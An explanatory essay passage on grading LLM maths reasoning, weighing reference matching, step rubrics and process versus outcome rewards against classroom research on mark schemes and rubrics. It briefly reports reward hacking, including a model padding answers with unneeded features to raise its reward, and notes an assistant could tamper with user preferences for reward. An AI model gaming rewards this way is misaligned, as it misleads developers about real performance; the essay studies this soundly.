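This is good evidence for grading the reasoning, but the grader did not match solutions to a reference. The instructions for writing rubrics forbid separate criteria for particular methods. In the example given to Gemini, a student can earn full marks for proving that four points form a square by using side lengths, angles or diagonals. A similar rubric for the rectangle problem would require a proof that no other rectangle has a larger area. The solution with *t* would meet this requirement, but the calculus solution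 would lose marks for not ruling out a minimum. Mang and colleagues still see a risk to unusual solutions. Their scoring model stays fixed while the model in training improves, so the scoring model may come to undervalue new but valid reasoning.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how often an outcome reward credits the wrong steps. They sampled 1,000 solutions from a model with eight billion parameters and had a judge model examine each step.

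| Final answer | Steps | Judged right | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,928 | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| Wrong | 3,252 | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Half of the solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every step of a solution the same advantage, so training would have reinforced 350 wrong steps and discouraged 1,622 right ones. However, many of those 1,622 steps may have followed correctly from an earlier mistake. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so it accepted these steps, much as examiners do when they award follow-through marks. It is unclear how much a model would gain from credit for such steps.

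Xie and colleagues propose a remedy closer to reference matching. GPT-5 solves each problem several times, compares its right and wrong attempts, and writes a rubric of up to eight lines. Each item describes a key step from the "standard solution path", a common error, or especially clever or efficient reasoning. During training, a judge model identifies which items a solution satisfies and ties each one to a numbered step. The program compares that step's score with the scores of same-numbered steps in other solutions, then adds the result to the outcome advantage for that step only.

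In one of the published examples, *x* + 1/*y* = 3 and *y* + 1/*x* = 4, and the problem asks for *xy* + 1/(*xy*). The expected steps are to multiply the two equations, expand the product to *xy* + 2 + 1/(*xy*) = 12, and subtract 2 to get 10. A student could instead substitute *x* = 3 − 1/*y* into the second equation, solve for *y* and also get 10. That solution contains none of the expected steps and misses the bonus item, which rewards finding the answer without solving for *x* or *y*.

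The effect of training on the substitution depends on the judge. If the judge links no step to the missing items, the solution gets no rubric adjustment and keeps its outcome credit. If it links a missing item to one of the steps, that step scores below its counterparts and training discourages it.

Xie and colleagues report the following averages over six maths tests.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
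|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Outcome reward | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| One rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric scores for separate steps | 72.5 | 75.8 |

The model trained with separate step scores also reasoned more reliably on AIME 2025. All 14 of its right answers came from solutions without a wrong step, compared with 10 of 12 for the model trained with one score per solution. These results are only suggestive because they come from a single attempt at each of 30 problems. The model trained with one score per solution also repeatedly rechecked and rewrote the same steps in 48.1% of its responses, compared with 26.5% for the model trained with step scores.

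The researchers also trained the smaller model with one kind of rubric item at a time. It averaged 71.4 when rewarded only for the expected steps and 72.0 when penalised only for the common errors. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require rewarding the standard path. Penalising errors worked at least as well, and it does no harm to a valid alternative that avoids them.

Supporters of matching can cite another result from the same paper. In a sample of 100 solutions, those with right answers contained 74.2% of the expected steps, while those with wrong answers contained only 24.7%. Agreement with the standard path is a useful but imperfect sign of correctness, since solutions with right answers still lacked about a quarter of the expected steps.

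### Reasoning that people endorse

Two papers developed the argument from safety. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using either final answers alone or human-written solutions. Some versions used a reward model to choose among 96 sampled solutions, while the others took the most common answer.

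| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

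The two kinds of training led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but the reasoning behind right answers differed a good deal. One solution from a model trained on final answers included the line "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct number of face masks. The best version overall combined human solutions with further training against a reward model. It reduced faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%, and wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7%. The faulty-reasoning figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 3.5% in the table would be 0.5% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.5% if one rater was enough.

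The model trained on human solutions learned by imitating the expected path, which gives some support to teaching that path. The annotators who labelled steps saw the stored solution, but the researchers asked them to find the first major mistake, defined as false information or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. A valid alternative contains no such mistake, so the labels did not require the expected path. The researchers also tried replacing the annotators with a rule that compared the results of intermediate calculations as text. With labels from the rule, 15.9% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% with labels from people. This small difference favours judging validity over matching results.

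A reward model trained only on outcomes also learned to recognise sound steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. The researchers think recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that the result may hold only for simple maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

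Six months later, Lightman and colleagues made a similar comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. When a reward model trained on these labels chose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. The researchers also tried 234 exam questions too recent to have been in the training data, with 100 solutions to each. The reward model trained on steps chose a right answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for one trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

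These two reward models were trained on different data, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of feedback varied. Step feedback gave better results at every quantity of data. The researchers argue that this is because most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so marking one wrong conveys little, whereas step labels show where the first mistake is.

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer as well as more effective. A final result is a stand-in for what people want from a model, and a model may learn to exploit the difference. People who judge the steps can directly reward the reasoning they want, and they tend to select reasoning they understand. Safer methods sometimes make a model perform worse, a loss that AI researchers call an alignment tax. Here process supervision performed better, which OpenAI described as a negative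 alignment tax, "at least in the math domain".

The DeepMind paper adds an argument about tampering. If developers reward an AI assistant for how satisfied its users eventually are, the assistant could get more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If evaluators instead score each action as it happens, a later change in users' preferences doesn't raise the score of the action that caused it. However, evaluators must then understand the actions. To judge the steps of designing a computer chip, for example, they would need to be expert designers, whereas anyone with the right instruments could measure the chip's size and power use.

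According to OpenAI, process supervision also trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. The experiment did not test that claim, because Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not train the solution-writing model with it. Their results show that human step labels help to identify good solutions. Training on such labels may plausibly also produce reasoning that people endorse, and the DeepMind results suggest that it does, but for much easier problems.

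The claim is harder still to extend to reference matching, because OpenAI's labellers worked without reference solutions. The reward model trained on their labels could recognise unusual work, such as a correct solution to a trigonometry problem that the solution-writing model solved in only 0.1% of its attempts. A reference-matching grader would have given that solution full credit only if the reference used the same identities.

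A reference solution records one approved way of solving a problem, but a person who approves of it may approve equally of others. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, the approval came from another AI model. To apply the safety argument to matching, supporters would have to show that people endorse the reference solutions and that these solutions omit few of the steps people would endorse. The second condition may hold for short school problems, but it becomes less likely as problems get longer and allow more methods.

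Later work on process supervision has also moved away from human endorsement. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how researchers replaced expensive human labels with estimates from sampled continuations. Its own labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. These labels may be more accurate than people's and allow any valid route, but they show only that a step is correct, not that a person would approve of it.

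### Worked examples in the classroom

A simpler reason for teachers to favour a standard method is that beginners learn well from seeing one. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper published five experiments on how students learn algebra. In the last, according to Matuschak's notes on learning research, some students studied worked examples while others spent the same time solving problems. On a later test with similar problems, the students who had studied examples needed about half as long and made a fifth as many errors. They had no advantage on problems that differed even modestly from those they had studied.

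Researchers call the benefit the worked-example effect, and many later studies have found it. Likourezos and Kalyuga give the usual explanation, which comes from cognitive load theory. A beginner who has to find a solution keeps comparing the problem's current state with the goal and searching for a move that brings them closer. A worked example removes this search, which would otherwise take up most of the beginner's working memory and leave little for learning the method.

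The effect weakens as learners gain skill and can reverse, with experienced students learning more from solving problems themselves. Likourezos and Kalyuga call this the expertise-reversal effect. It suggests that expected steps should be a temporary support, as they are in *ExpRL*, which later switches to an outcome reward. The gains that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* achieved with hard problems are also consistent with the idea that beginners need to see the next step.

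But the experiments tested the effect of studying examples, not of deducting marks from students who later solved a problem differently. In AI training, the closer equivalent is probably fine-tuning on demonstrations rather than reference matching, and in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* fine-tuning made the small model worse. The classroom evidence is a good reason to show learners the expected steps, but a much weaker reason to penalise other steps. The lack of any gain on varied problems also suggests that learners who are shown a single method may learn little that carries over to different problems.

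### Consistent marking

Examiners apply strict mark schemes more consistently than looser ones. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2008) analysed 1,012 question parts from 38 exam papers set by two boards of Cambridge Assessment. Team leaders had re-marked some of each examiner's scripts, so Bramley could count how often the team leader and the examiner gave exactly the same mark. For some questions the scheme stated the only acceptable answer, such as a number or a single word, while for others it listed points worth credit, which examiners had to find in the student's own wording.

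| Marks available | Agreement with one acceptable answer | Agreement with a list of points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 89.7% |

The gap grew to about ten percentage points for questions worth five to nine marks. Agreement was lower again when a scheme listed more valid points than there were marks to award.

Bramley found that the figures roughly fit a simple model in which each mark is a separate decision with a fixed chance of disagreement. For a four-mark question graded against a list of points, the model predicts about 87% agreement (0.967⁴), slightly below the actual 89.7%. If the same rates held for a solution with ten separately marked steps, two graders would agree on every step 94% of the time under the strict kind of scheme and 71% under the looser kind.

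Consistent grading matters in training too, because GRPO can turn a small grading error into a large penalty for a correct solution. A program that compares results with a stored solution at least gives the same work the same score every time.

However, a consistent grader also repeats its mistakes. Random errors that penalize the solution with *t* one time and the calculus solution another will partly cancel out over many updates, but a rule that always withholds credit from the solution with *t* pushes in the same direction each time. Bramley makes a related point about exams, arguing that accepting only one of several valid answers might improve agreement but would greatly reduce a question's validity, or how well it tests what it is supposed to test. The figures are also only associations, since questions with one acceptable answer tend to be simpler in other ways. For questions worth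 ten marks or more, examiners agreed better when the scheme described levels of quality than when it listed points, although those questions came from only a few subjects.

Bramley suggests that examiners can sometimes narrow the question instead. If a question asks for two types of rock, three answers are acceptable: igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. If it asks for two types other than igneous, only sedimentary and metamorphic are left, and examiners should agree more often without rejecting correct answers. The new question may be unfair to a student who knows igneous rock and just one other type, but the student can at least see what is required.

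Criticism of strict criteria often rests on weak evidence. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) collected 93 passages critical of rubrics from 27 publications and examined the evidence behind each. With a few exceptions, they found it neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many also assumed that teachers use rubrics only for final grades, and overlooked their use for feedback while students are still learning.

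Critics of rubrics complained of standardisation, a narrower curriculum and "criteria compliance", in which students work to satisfy the criteria instead of learning the subject. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, the criticisms that the review did not refute largely disappear when teachers use rubrics for feedback.

Like formative feedback, a training reward is meant to produce improvement, but it lacks the explanation and revision that seem to make rubrics work. Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, compared classroom studies by how much student performance had improved. In the successful ones, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students revised their work after receiving feedback or assessing themselves. A model trained with GRPO usually gets a number with no explanation, and doesn't revise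 the solution that earned it. The review by Panadero and Jonsson also concerns rubrics in general, many of which describe qualities of good work without prescribing the steps to produce it. Weak evidence against rubrics is a reason to doubt sweeping criticism of them, but it doesn't show that marking against a single model answer is harmless.

### When the method is the lesson

Supporters of expected steps can concede that matching sometimes marks down a correct solution and still defend it when the course is teaching the standard method. The DeepMind researchers note that in education the reasoning steps may be of interest in their own right. Suppose a class is learning to differentiate and the teacher sets the rectangle problem as practice. The solution with *t* is a complete proof, but the teacher can't tell from it whether the student can differentiate.

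The solution with *t* is short because the area is a quadratic expression, so completing the square gives the maximum. If the next exercise is to find the largest open box that can be folded from a square sheet of card, the volume is a cubic expression, and the student can no longer solve it by completing the square but can still use differentiation. A student who avoided calculus on the easy problem has missed the practice needed for the harder one, so the teacher is right to withhold the method mark.

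A developer can use the same defence when building a tutor that must explain the method in a school's textbook, or when calculations must be in a form that auditors already know how to check. But the defence applies only when the method is part of the task. When a question begins "Use differentiation to find", everyone knows which steps will earn marks, and a solution that ignores the instruction does not fully answer the question. The word problems in GSM8K and the competition problems in AIME require only an answer. A model that solves such a problem by an unexpected route has done everything required, so lowering its reward for the route needs some other justification.

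## The case against: what graded model answers do to students' methods

Critics of grading against model answers worry less about the marks a student loses for solving the rectangle problem with *t* than about the effect on later questions, because students notice what earns marks and change how they work. Studies of schools and colleges give some support to this concern, but they rarely separate the effects of marking from those of the teaching around it. Applying the findings to AI models requires a further argument, because a reward changes a model directly, without a teacher in between.

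### A successful geometry class

*When Good Teaching Leads to Bad Results* (Schoenfeld, 1988) describes a tenth-grade geometry class in a highly regarded suburban school district in upstate New York. The researchers visited the class at least once a week during the 1983–84 school year and filmed some of its lessons, including a complete two-week unit near the end of the course. The 20 students in the class and 210 students in eleven other classes filled in an 80-item questionnaire about their view of mathematics. The researchers also visited the other classes from time to time to check that the first one was typical.

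The class did well by ordinary standards, scoring in the top 15% on the Regents examination, the state's uniform test for the course. The teacher lectured little, had students present their solutions at the board and led them to the right answer when they went wrong. Schoenfeld found the teacher effective by the system's standards and doesn't blame him for the results.

The filmed unit dealt partly with constructions, in which students draw a figure using only a straightedge and a compass. One construction appeared on the exam, worth 2 of the 100 points. Students earned those points by drawing the right arcs with reasonable precision, and they did not have to explain why the method worked. A construction that was right in principle but drawn inaccurately earned nothing.

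The teacher prepared his students for this. He presented each construction as numbered steps, which they copied and practised, and they spent about 90% of the unit's class time with their instruments in hand. In one lesson he sent six students to the board to present homework, but he had only one board compass, so they took turns. Drawing their constructions carefully took twenty minutes in total. Schoenfeld points out that they could have sketched their answers at the start and discussed why they were right.

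The teacher also taught a trick for telling two constructions apart. The circle that touches all three sides of a triangle has its centre where the angle bisectors meet, and the circle through the three corners has its centre where the perpendicular bisectors of the sides meet. Students who forgot which was which were to sketch the angle bisectors of an uneven triangle and compare the distances from their meeting point to the corners. These are plainly unequal, so the point can't be the centre of the outer circle and must be the centre of the inner one. The class never discussed the geometrical reason, which is that every point on an angle bisector is equally far from the two sides of the angle, so the point where the bisectors meet is equally far from all three sides.

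Proofs carried more weight. Students had to memorise a dozen required proofs, one of which appeared on the exam for 10 points. They had to write every proof in two columns, with numbered statements on the left and a numbered reason for each on the right. Schoenfeld gives an example of an argument that most mathematicians would accept. In a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC*, a line joins *A* to the midpoint *D* of *BC*. The triangles *ABD* and *ACD* have three pairs of equal sides, so they are identical in shape and size, and the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. A student who wrote the proof as a paragraph like this would have lost substantial credit on the exam and in every class the researchers observed.

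The format took a long time to learn. Students wanted to know whether they had to list the given facts again (yes) and whether two statements with the same reason could share a line (no). In one recording, questions of form took up 22 of the 37 minutes the class spent discussing work on the board. These discussions became rarer once students had mastered the format, but Schoenfeld thinks they had by then come to see the form of an answer as at least as important as its substance. In several recordings, high-school and college students solved a proof problem in two or three minutes, announced that they would now "do it properly", and spent as long as ten to fifteen minutes writing it out in the correct form.

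Students also came to expect that problems would be short. The unit test contained 25, which left about two minutes and ten seconds for each. Across the twelve classes, students said on average that a typical homework problem should take 2.2 minutes if you understand the material, and that 11.7 minutes is a reasonable time to work on a problem before you know it is impossible. They largely agreed that school mathematics is mostly facts and procedures to memorise, with an average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 ("very true") to 4 ("not at all true"). The teacher had told his students to think about the mathematics and not to memorise blindly, but Schoenfeld argues that they learned the opposite from the marks and the daily routine.

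Earlier interviews had led Schoenfeld to suspect that such lessons do harm. College students solved a proof problem that established all the properties of a certain circle, then had to construct that circle. Nearly a third began with guesses that contradicted what they had just proved. Schoenfeld argued that the students had only seen proofs confirm what somebody already knew, so they did not think of proofs as a way to find anything out.

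This is a single case study without a control group. The researchers saw little difference in substance between the first class and the eleven others, which shows that the first was typical but leaves no contrasting class to compare it with. Students may have already held some of their beliefs, and Schoenfeld allows that the course may only have reinforced these. Schoenfeld also cites a national test in which 13-year-olds had to work out how many 36-seat buses would carry 1,128 soldiers. About 70% did the long division correctly, but only 23% gave the right answer, 32, and 29% wrote "31 remainder 12". Calculating without thinking about the question was evidently common, but the test doesn't show that marking caused it.

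The exam's effect on students also depended on the teacher. A construction was worth 2 points on the exam, and he had students drill constructions for days. Another teacher could have spent half that time on explanations and risked no more than those 2 points. Schoenfeld also blames textbooks, because they break the subject into small procedures that students can apply without thinking.

The marking in this class also differs from reference matching. Students lost credit for inaccurate drawing and the wrong layout, not for a different argument. The paragraph about triangle *ABC* gives the same proof as its two-column version. The study therefore applies most directly to rewards that depend on how a solution looks, such as the text similarity in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. The twelve required proofs are closer to reference solutions, but Schoenfeld objects that students memorized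 them, not that examiners rejected other proofs.

### Working to the criteria

Students who can read the grading criteria in advance may start to organise their work around them. Torrance, Colley and colleagues (2005), in *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress*, studied this in colleges, school sixth forms, workplaces and adult classes in England and North Wales. They interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessment, from workplace supervisors to senior exam board staff. They also observed teaching and assessment, and received 260 replies to 890 questionnaires.

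Coaching was widespread. On vocational courses at the same level as A-levels, students got sheets listing what each grade required, and some tutors handed out templates and bullet points to follow. Students resubmitted drafts after receiving comments, and one tutor was willing to look at a piece of work three times. When asked what an A required, a business student fluently described analysing, evaluating and linking points, then laughed and added, "Mind you, actually doing it's another thing."

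Workplace assessors often helped by asking leading questions. One asked a trainee mechanic why brake pipes rust on the inside. The trainee mentioned water, and the assessor supplied the rest of the answer, that brake fluid absorbs moisture.

Torrance and colleagues found that clear criteria and detailed help led more students to stay on their courses and gain qualifications. But the researchers question what these students had succeeded at, and warn that "criteria compliance" may be replacing learning. Torrance (2007) is firmer in *Assessment as learning*, saying that assessment has come to dominate the learning experience completely.

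The evidence for the coaching is much better than the evidence for the loss of learning. Interviews and observations can show how tutors and students worked, but not how much the same students would have learned with vaguer criteria or less help. Panadero and Jonsson's objection that critics of rubrics often lack direct evidence applies to the claim about lost learning.

The official criteria also left students a good deal of freedom, because an essay can "evaluate" something in many ways. The prescribed path came from templates that tutors wrote. As in Schoenfeld's class, the people preparing students for the assessment narrowed the work more than the assessment required.

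In the United States, Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, made a similar complaint about writing tests. Mabry accepts that standardised assessment makes scores more reliable and schools easier to compare, but argues that standardised writing is not good writing, because good writing demands individual expression. The point about reliability fits Bramley's figures on marker agreement. The judgement about quality only partly applies to mathematics, because similarity arguably makes essays worse but doesn't make calculus solutions less correct. A class of students could, however, lose a second method to fall back on when the standard one fails.

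### What a list of criteria leaves out

Criteria can also mislead markers. University lecturers often mark work that has no single right answer, such as essays, designs and performances, against a list of criteria given to students in advance. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, described six difficulties with this practice and refined the descriptions in conversations with academics. Some recognised a difficulty immediately, and others only once they came across it in their own marking. Sadler doesn't estimate how common the difficulties are.

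Markers seldom work through the criteria one at a time. They form an overall view as they read, which sometimes doesn't match the total of the separate scores. They may consider a piece brilliant though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre though it does well on all of them. When this happens, they often adjust the scores until the total fits their overall view. They don't like to discuss this with students or colleagues, because it looks like fudging.

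Sometimes a marker knows exactly what makes a piece good, but it isn't on the list of criteria. Students have in effect been promised that only the listed criteria will count, so the marker can't openly give credit for anything else. Longer lists would not remove the problem. Rubrics for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from published lists and could have found more. Adding up the scores also ignores how the criteria work together. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and two strengths together may improve a piece a lot or hardly at all, depending on the pair.

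Markers who agree on a grade often disagree about the criteria behind it, so two markers may give a solution the same total while crediting different steps. Process supervision would train the model on this disagreement because it rewards individual steps, while a method that uses only the total would hide it.

Sadler proposes a demanding test that a list of criteria fails if some outstanding work does not excel on all of them, or if some work that is strong on all of them is not good. If agreement with the reference is the criterion, *StructReward* fails both parts on the rectangle problem, because it gives the complete proof with *t* a low score and the unexplained "5 times 5 is 25" full marks.

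Sadler wants to explore better ways of judging work as a whole, but these are less necessary in mathematics. Sadler wants them because only human judgement can confirm an essay's grade. A proof is correct or not, whatever the marker's impression of it. A grader that can follow an unfamiliar argument can therefore drop the list of expected steps without relying on an overall impression. Sadler's evidence also concerns markers, with little on how students change their methods in response to grading.

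### How far exams change teaching

Researchers in language teaching call the influence of tests on instruction *washback*. In *Examining Washback*, Wall and Alderson (1992) studied how Sri Lanka's O-level exam in English as a second language affected lessons. According to Glover's summary, teachers limited lesson content to what the exam tested and spent more time on reading and writing. These changes affected lesson content more than teaching methods.

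Governments have tried to use this influence deliberately, with mixed success. Umashankar's *Washback effects of speaking assessment of teaching English in Sri Lankan schools* describes how the country introduced speaking tests to promote the teaching of spoken English. Al Hinai surveyed teachers nationwide, observed classes and conducted interviews to study a new English exam in another school system, and concluded that using an exam to change teaching doesn't always have the desired results. Glover also cites 1996 research in which teachers reported putting less emphasis on complex thinking because of a test, but this was the teachers' own account.

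The Sri Lankan findings weaken the claim that an exam dictates how teachers teach, but they are less reassuring about mathematics than they seem. In an English course, reading and speaking are topics and how to teach them is a separate question, whereas in mathematics a method of solution is itself a topic. If a mark scheme gives credit for calculus and none for completing the square, a teacher who covers only what the exam rewards may leave out completing the square, and students would then learn one fewer method even if the teacher's style stayed the same.

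### From students to models

Teachers decide how to respond to an exam, so its effect on students can be weaker or stronger than its marks suggest. In reinforcement learning, the reward directly determines which solutions become more likely. The effect should usually be stronger in models, because there is no teacher to teach the alternative method despite its lower marks. There is also no teacher to spend days drilling students over 2 points, but GRPO can magnify a small difference too, as it does when a single solution with *t* scores slightly below the rest of its group.

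If this part of the comparison holds, even a small weight on matching the reference should make alternative methods rarer on problems that a model nearly always solves. On problems it often fails, the effect should be weaker or even reversed, as in the *StructReward* groups with many wrong answers.

Another difference is that the students in the study by Torrance and colleagues could read what an A required and plan their work accordingly. A model in training usually has no access to the reference solution or the scoring rule, so it has to produce a matching solution by chance before the reward can reinforce it. This should weaken the effect, especially early in training. The exercises in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* are an exception, because the prompt contains the expert's earlier steps, much like a template that a tutor has half filled in.

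Over thousands of problems, training can still create a preference that nobody has stated. Its strength should depend on how uniform the references are. If nearly every reference for a maximum problem uses calculus, the updates all favor calculus. The updates partly cancel out if half the references complete the square instead, and the model should keep both methods. Developers could check this by training one copy of a model on references that share a method and another on references whose methods vary.

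Students also have motives besides marks. They may enjoy a neat solution, or use the examiner's method in the exam and their own everywhere else. These motives protect alternative methods, and a model in training has no obvious counterpart to them. The original version of GRPO penalizes drifting too far from the starting model, but this slows all change and gives the model no reason to prefer a neat proof. Reference-based grading should therefore displace alternative methods more strongly in models than in students.

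The students who solved a proof quickly and then wrote it out "properly" separated finding a solution from presenting it. The unscored monologue in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* lets a model do the same. If models behave like these students, their methods should stay more varied in the monologue than in the scored steps, and someone who looked only at the scored steps would overestimate how much those methods had narrowed.

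The comparison between students and models is hardest to make for beliefs. Schoenfeld's main concern was that students drew general conclusions about mathematics, which then affected work that nobody was marking. A student who thinks that every solvable problem takes a few minutes will give up on a long one at home as well as in class. Training can also affect how a model handles problems outside the training set, but there is no reason to expect the model to form a mistaken idea about the subject. This probably weakens the comparison, since the direct effect on rewarded problems would still apply to models but the wider effect on attitudes might not.

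To find out, researchers could reward a model for matching references in calculus and then count the different methods it uses in geometry, where it had not been rewarded this way. If the model used fewer methods there too, the effect of training would be as general as the one Schoenfeld describes. If it used fewer only in calculus, the direct effect of the reward would be enough to explain the change. Another test could follow an observation by the psychologist Max Wertheimer, which Schoenfeld recounts. Students had learned to find the area of a parallelogram by cutting off a triangle and moving it to the other side. They could reproduce the argument correctly, but they got stuck when Wertheimer drew the parallelogram in an unusual position. A model that had learned the expected steps in the same way should do well on standard versions of a problem and badly on versions that need the same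 idea in a different arrangement.

The pressure to use a set layout, however, should fade faster in models than it did in students. *StructReward* gives a little credit for the required format, much as examiners in New York took off credit for the wrong one. A model would probably learn the format early, and once every solution in a group has it, the credit no longer affects their advantages.

Human markers also have some discretion. The academics in Sadler's account adjust scores that seem wrong to them, and exam boards tell examiners to credit valid methods that the scheme doesn't list. A program that compares results with one stored solution can't make such exceptions, so the effect should be stronger than in a well-run exam. Alternative methods should therefore survive better if a judge model can overrule the comparison, even with the same stored references.

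A mild preference for one method can also build up through repetition. A student might solve the rectangle problem once or twice in a course, while a model may attempt it in many groups of attempts. Suppose a model uses *t* in a quarter of its attempts, and each update reduces the odds of *t* against the other methods by a tenth. After 20 updates, *t* appears in about 4% of attempts, and the share of groups of eight with at least one solution using *t* has fallen from 90% to 27%. Introducing an outcome reward at this stage would not specifically favor *t*, because all correct methods would earn the same reward. Real updates are less regular than in this example.

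Repeated sampling also makes the effect easier to measure. A teacher can't tell from one exam script whether a student has forgotten the method with *t* or just prefers calculus, but researchers can have a model attempt the same problem many times. If 4% of its solutions used *t*, a set of 64 attempts would still contain at least one such solution about 93% of the time, so the method would be rare but not lost. Researchers can also ask the model for a solution without calculus. If it succeeds on request but almost never uses *t* otherwise, it is like the college students who had proved what they needed and then didn't use it.

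Unlike Schoenfeld, researchers who study models can have a proper control group. They can train identical copies of one model on the same problems and change only the reward. If the critics are right about the cause, valid alternative methods should become rarer under reference matching than under validity judging, and the gap should be widest on problems the model already solves reliably. If these methods become equally rare under both rewards, the narrowing must come from something the two kinds of training share rather than from rewarding the expected path.

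## The case for grading only the final answer

Supporters of outcome rewards would check only the final answer, however the student or model reached it. Valid alternative methods then get full credit, though lucky guesses do too. Nobody has to write a reference solution or judge an unfamiliar step.

### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

DeepSeek's developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero largely this way. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had taught it to. The developers argue that solutions written by people often leave out this kind of checking.

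Reference solutions tend to have the same gap. Suppose a model solves the rectangle problem by calculus in five matching steps and adds a sensible check by noting that a 4 by 6 rectangle has an area of only 24. The number 24 isn't in the reference, so the share of matching steps under *StructReward* falls from 5/5 to 5/6.

The developers also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, the steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, the correctness of a step is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels cost too much at scale. Third, a model trained against a learned grader ends up exploiting the grader's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking, and retraining the grader takes computing power and complicates the process. The developers published no figures for these attempts. They found process reward models good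 at picking the best of several finished solutions, and they cautioned that their own failure didn't prove the approach unworkable.

*ExpRL* shows how hard it can be to define a step. Its researchers split solutions at a marker that the model already used between steps. After training with process rewards, many solutions contained one marked step or none. The researchers attribute this to a length penalty, because a model trained without it kept writing solutions with varying numbers of steps. But that was a different version of the model, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

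The objection about judging steps applies less to reference matching, since a program can compare two results without determining whether either is correct. A fixed rule also has no learned judgement to fool, but a model can still exploit how the rule awards points. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a model had to name the smallest sufficient set of features, and an error-free program scored its choices. The first version of the reward gave more weight to including the necessary features than to leaving out the others. Within 25 training steps, the model was adding unnecessary features to its answers. Its reward rose slightly, while the share of answers with exactly the smallest set fell from 58% to 33%. A right-or-wrong reward gives a model fewer ways to do this because it offers no partial credit.

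DeepSeek's results also show a weakness of outcome rewards. The developers first tried them on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when the developers instead fine-tuned it on solutions generated with DeepSeek-R1. Less capable models may therefore need training on good solutions.

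### A partial return to grading the reasoning

DeepSeek has since gone back to rewarding the reasoning in mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out that many proofs have no final answer to check. They trained a verifier, a model that scores a whole proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored sample proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs.

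This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score but report faults that did not exist. The researchers trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. The reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the model's assessment of its own proof at 0.24. Using a large amount of computing to write and revise its proofs, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90.

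The verifier sees no reference solution. It should give full marks to the proof with *t* and no marks to "5 times 5 is 25". It also scores the proof as a whole, so nobody has to define a step. The researchers retrained the verifier on new proofs to keep up with the improving proof writer, using no human labels in the last two rounds. DeepSeek has thus returned to rewarding sound reasoning, but without scoring separate steps or comparing proofs with a reference.

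Practice elsewhere varies. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers used only problems that a program can check, so they did not have to train a reward model whose errors might dominate the signal. In medical reasoning, by contrast, *FaithMed* (2026) reports the largest gains from step rewards, which raised accuracy by 9.2 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 8.7 points for a four-billion-parameter one. Adding one process score for the whole response worked less reliably. The step-reward method compares steps that serve the same purpose in weighing medical evidence, so a step may be easier to define there than in general reasoning.

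### When step rewards fail

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) wanted models to solve a problem when the given facts were sufficient and to answer "Unknown" when they weren't. In one set of problems, a model had to work through 5 to 14 linked equations to find the price of a restaurant dish. The researchers had removed a necessary equation from half the problems. Another set tested chains of logical implications.

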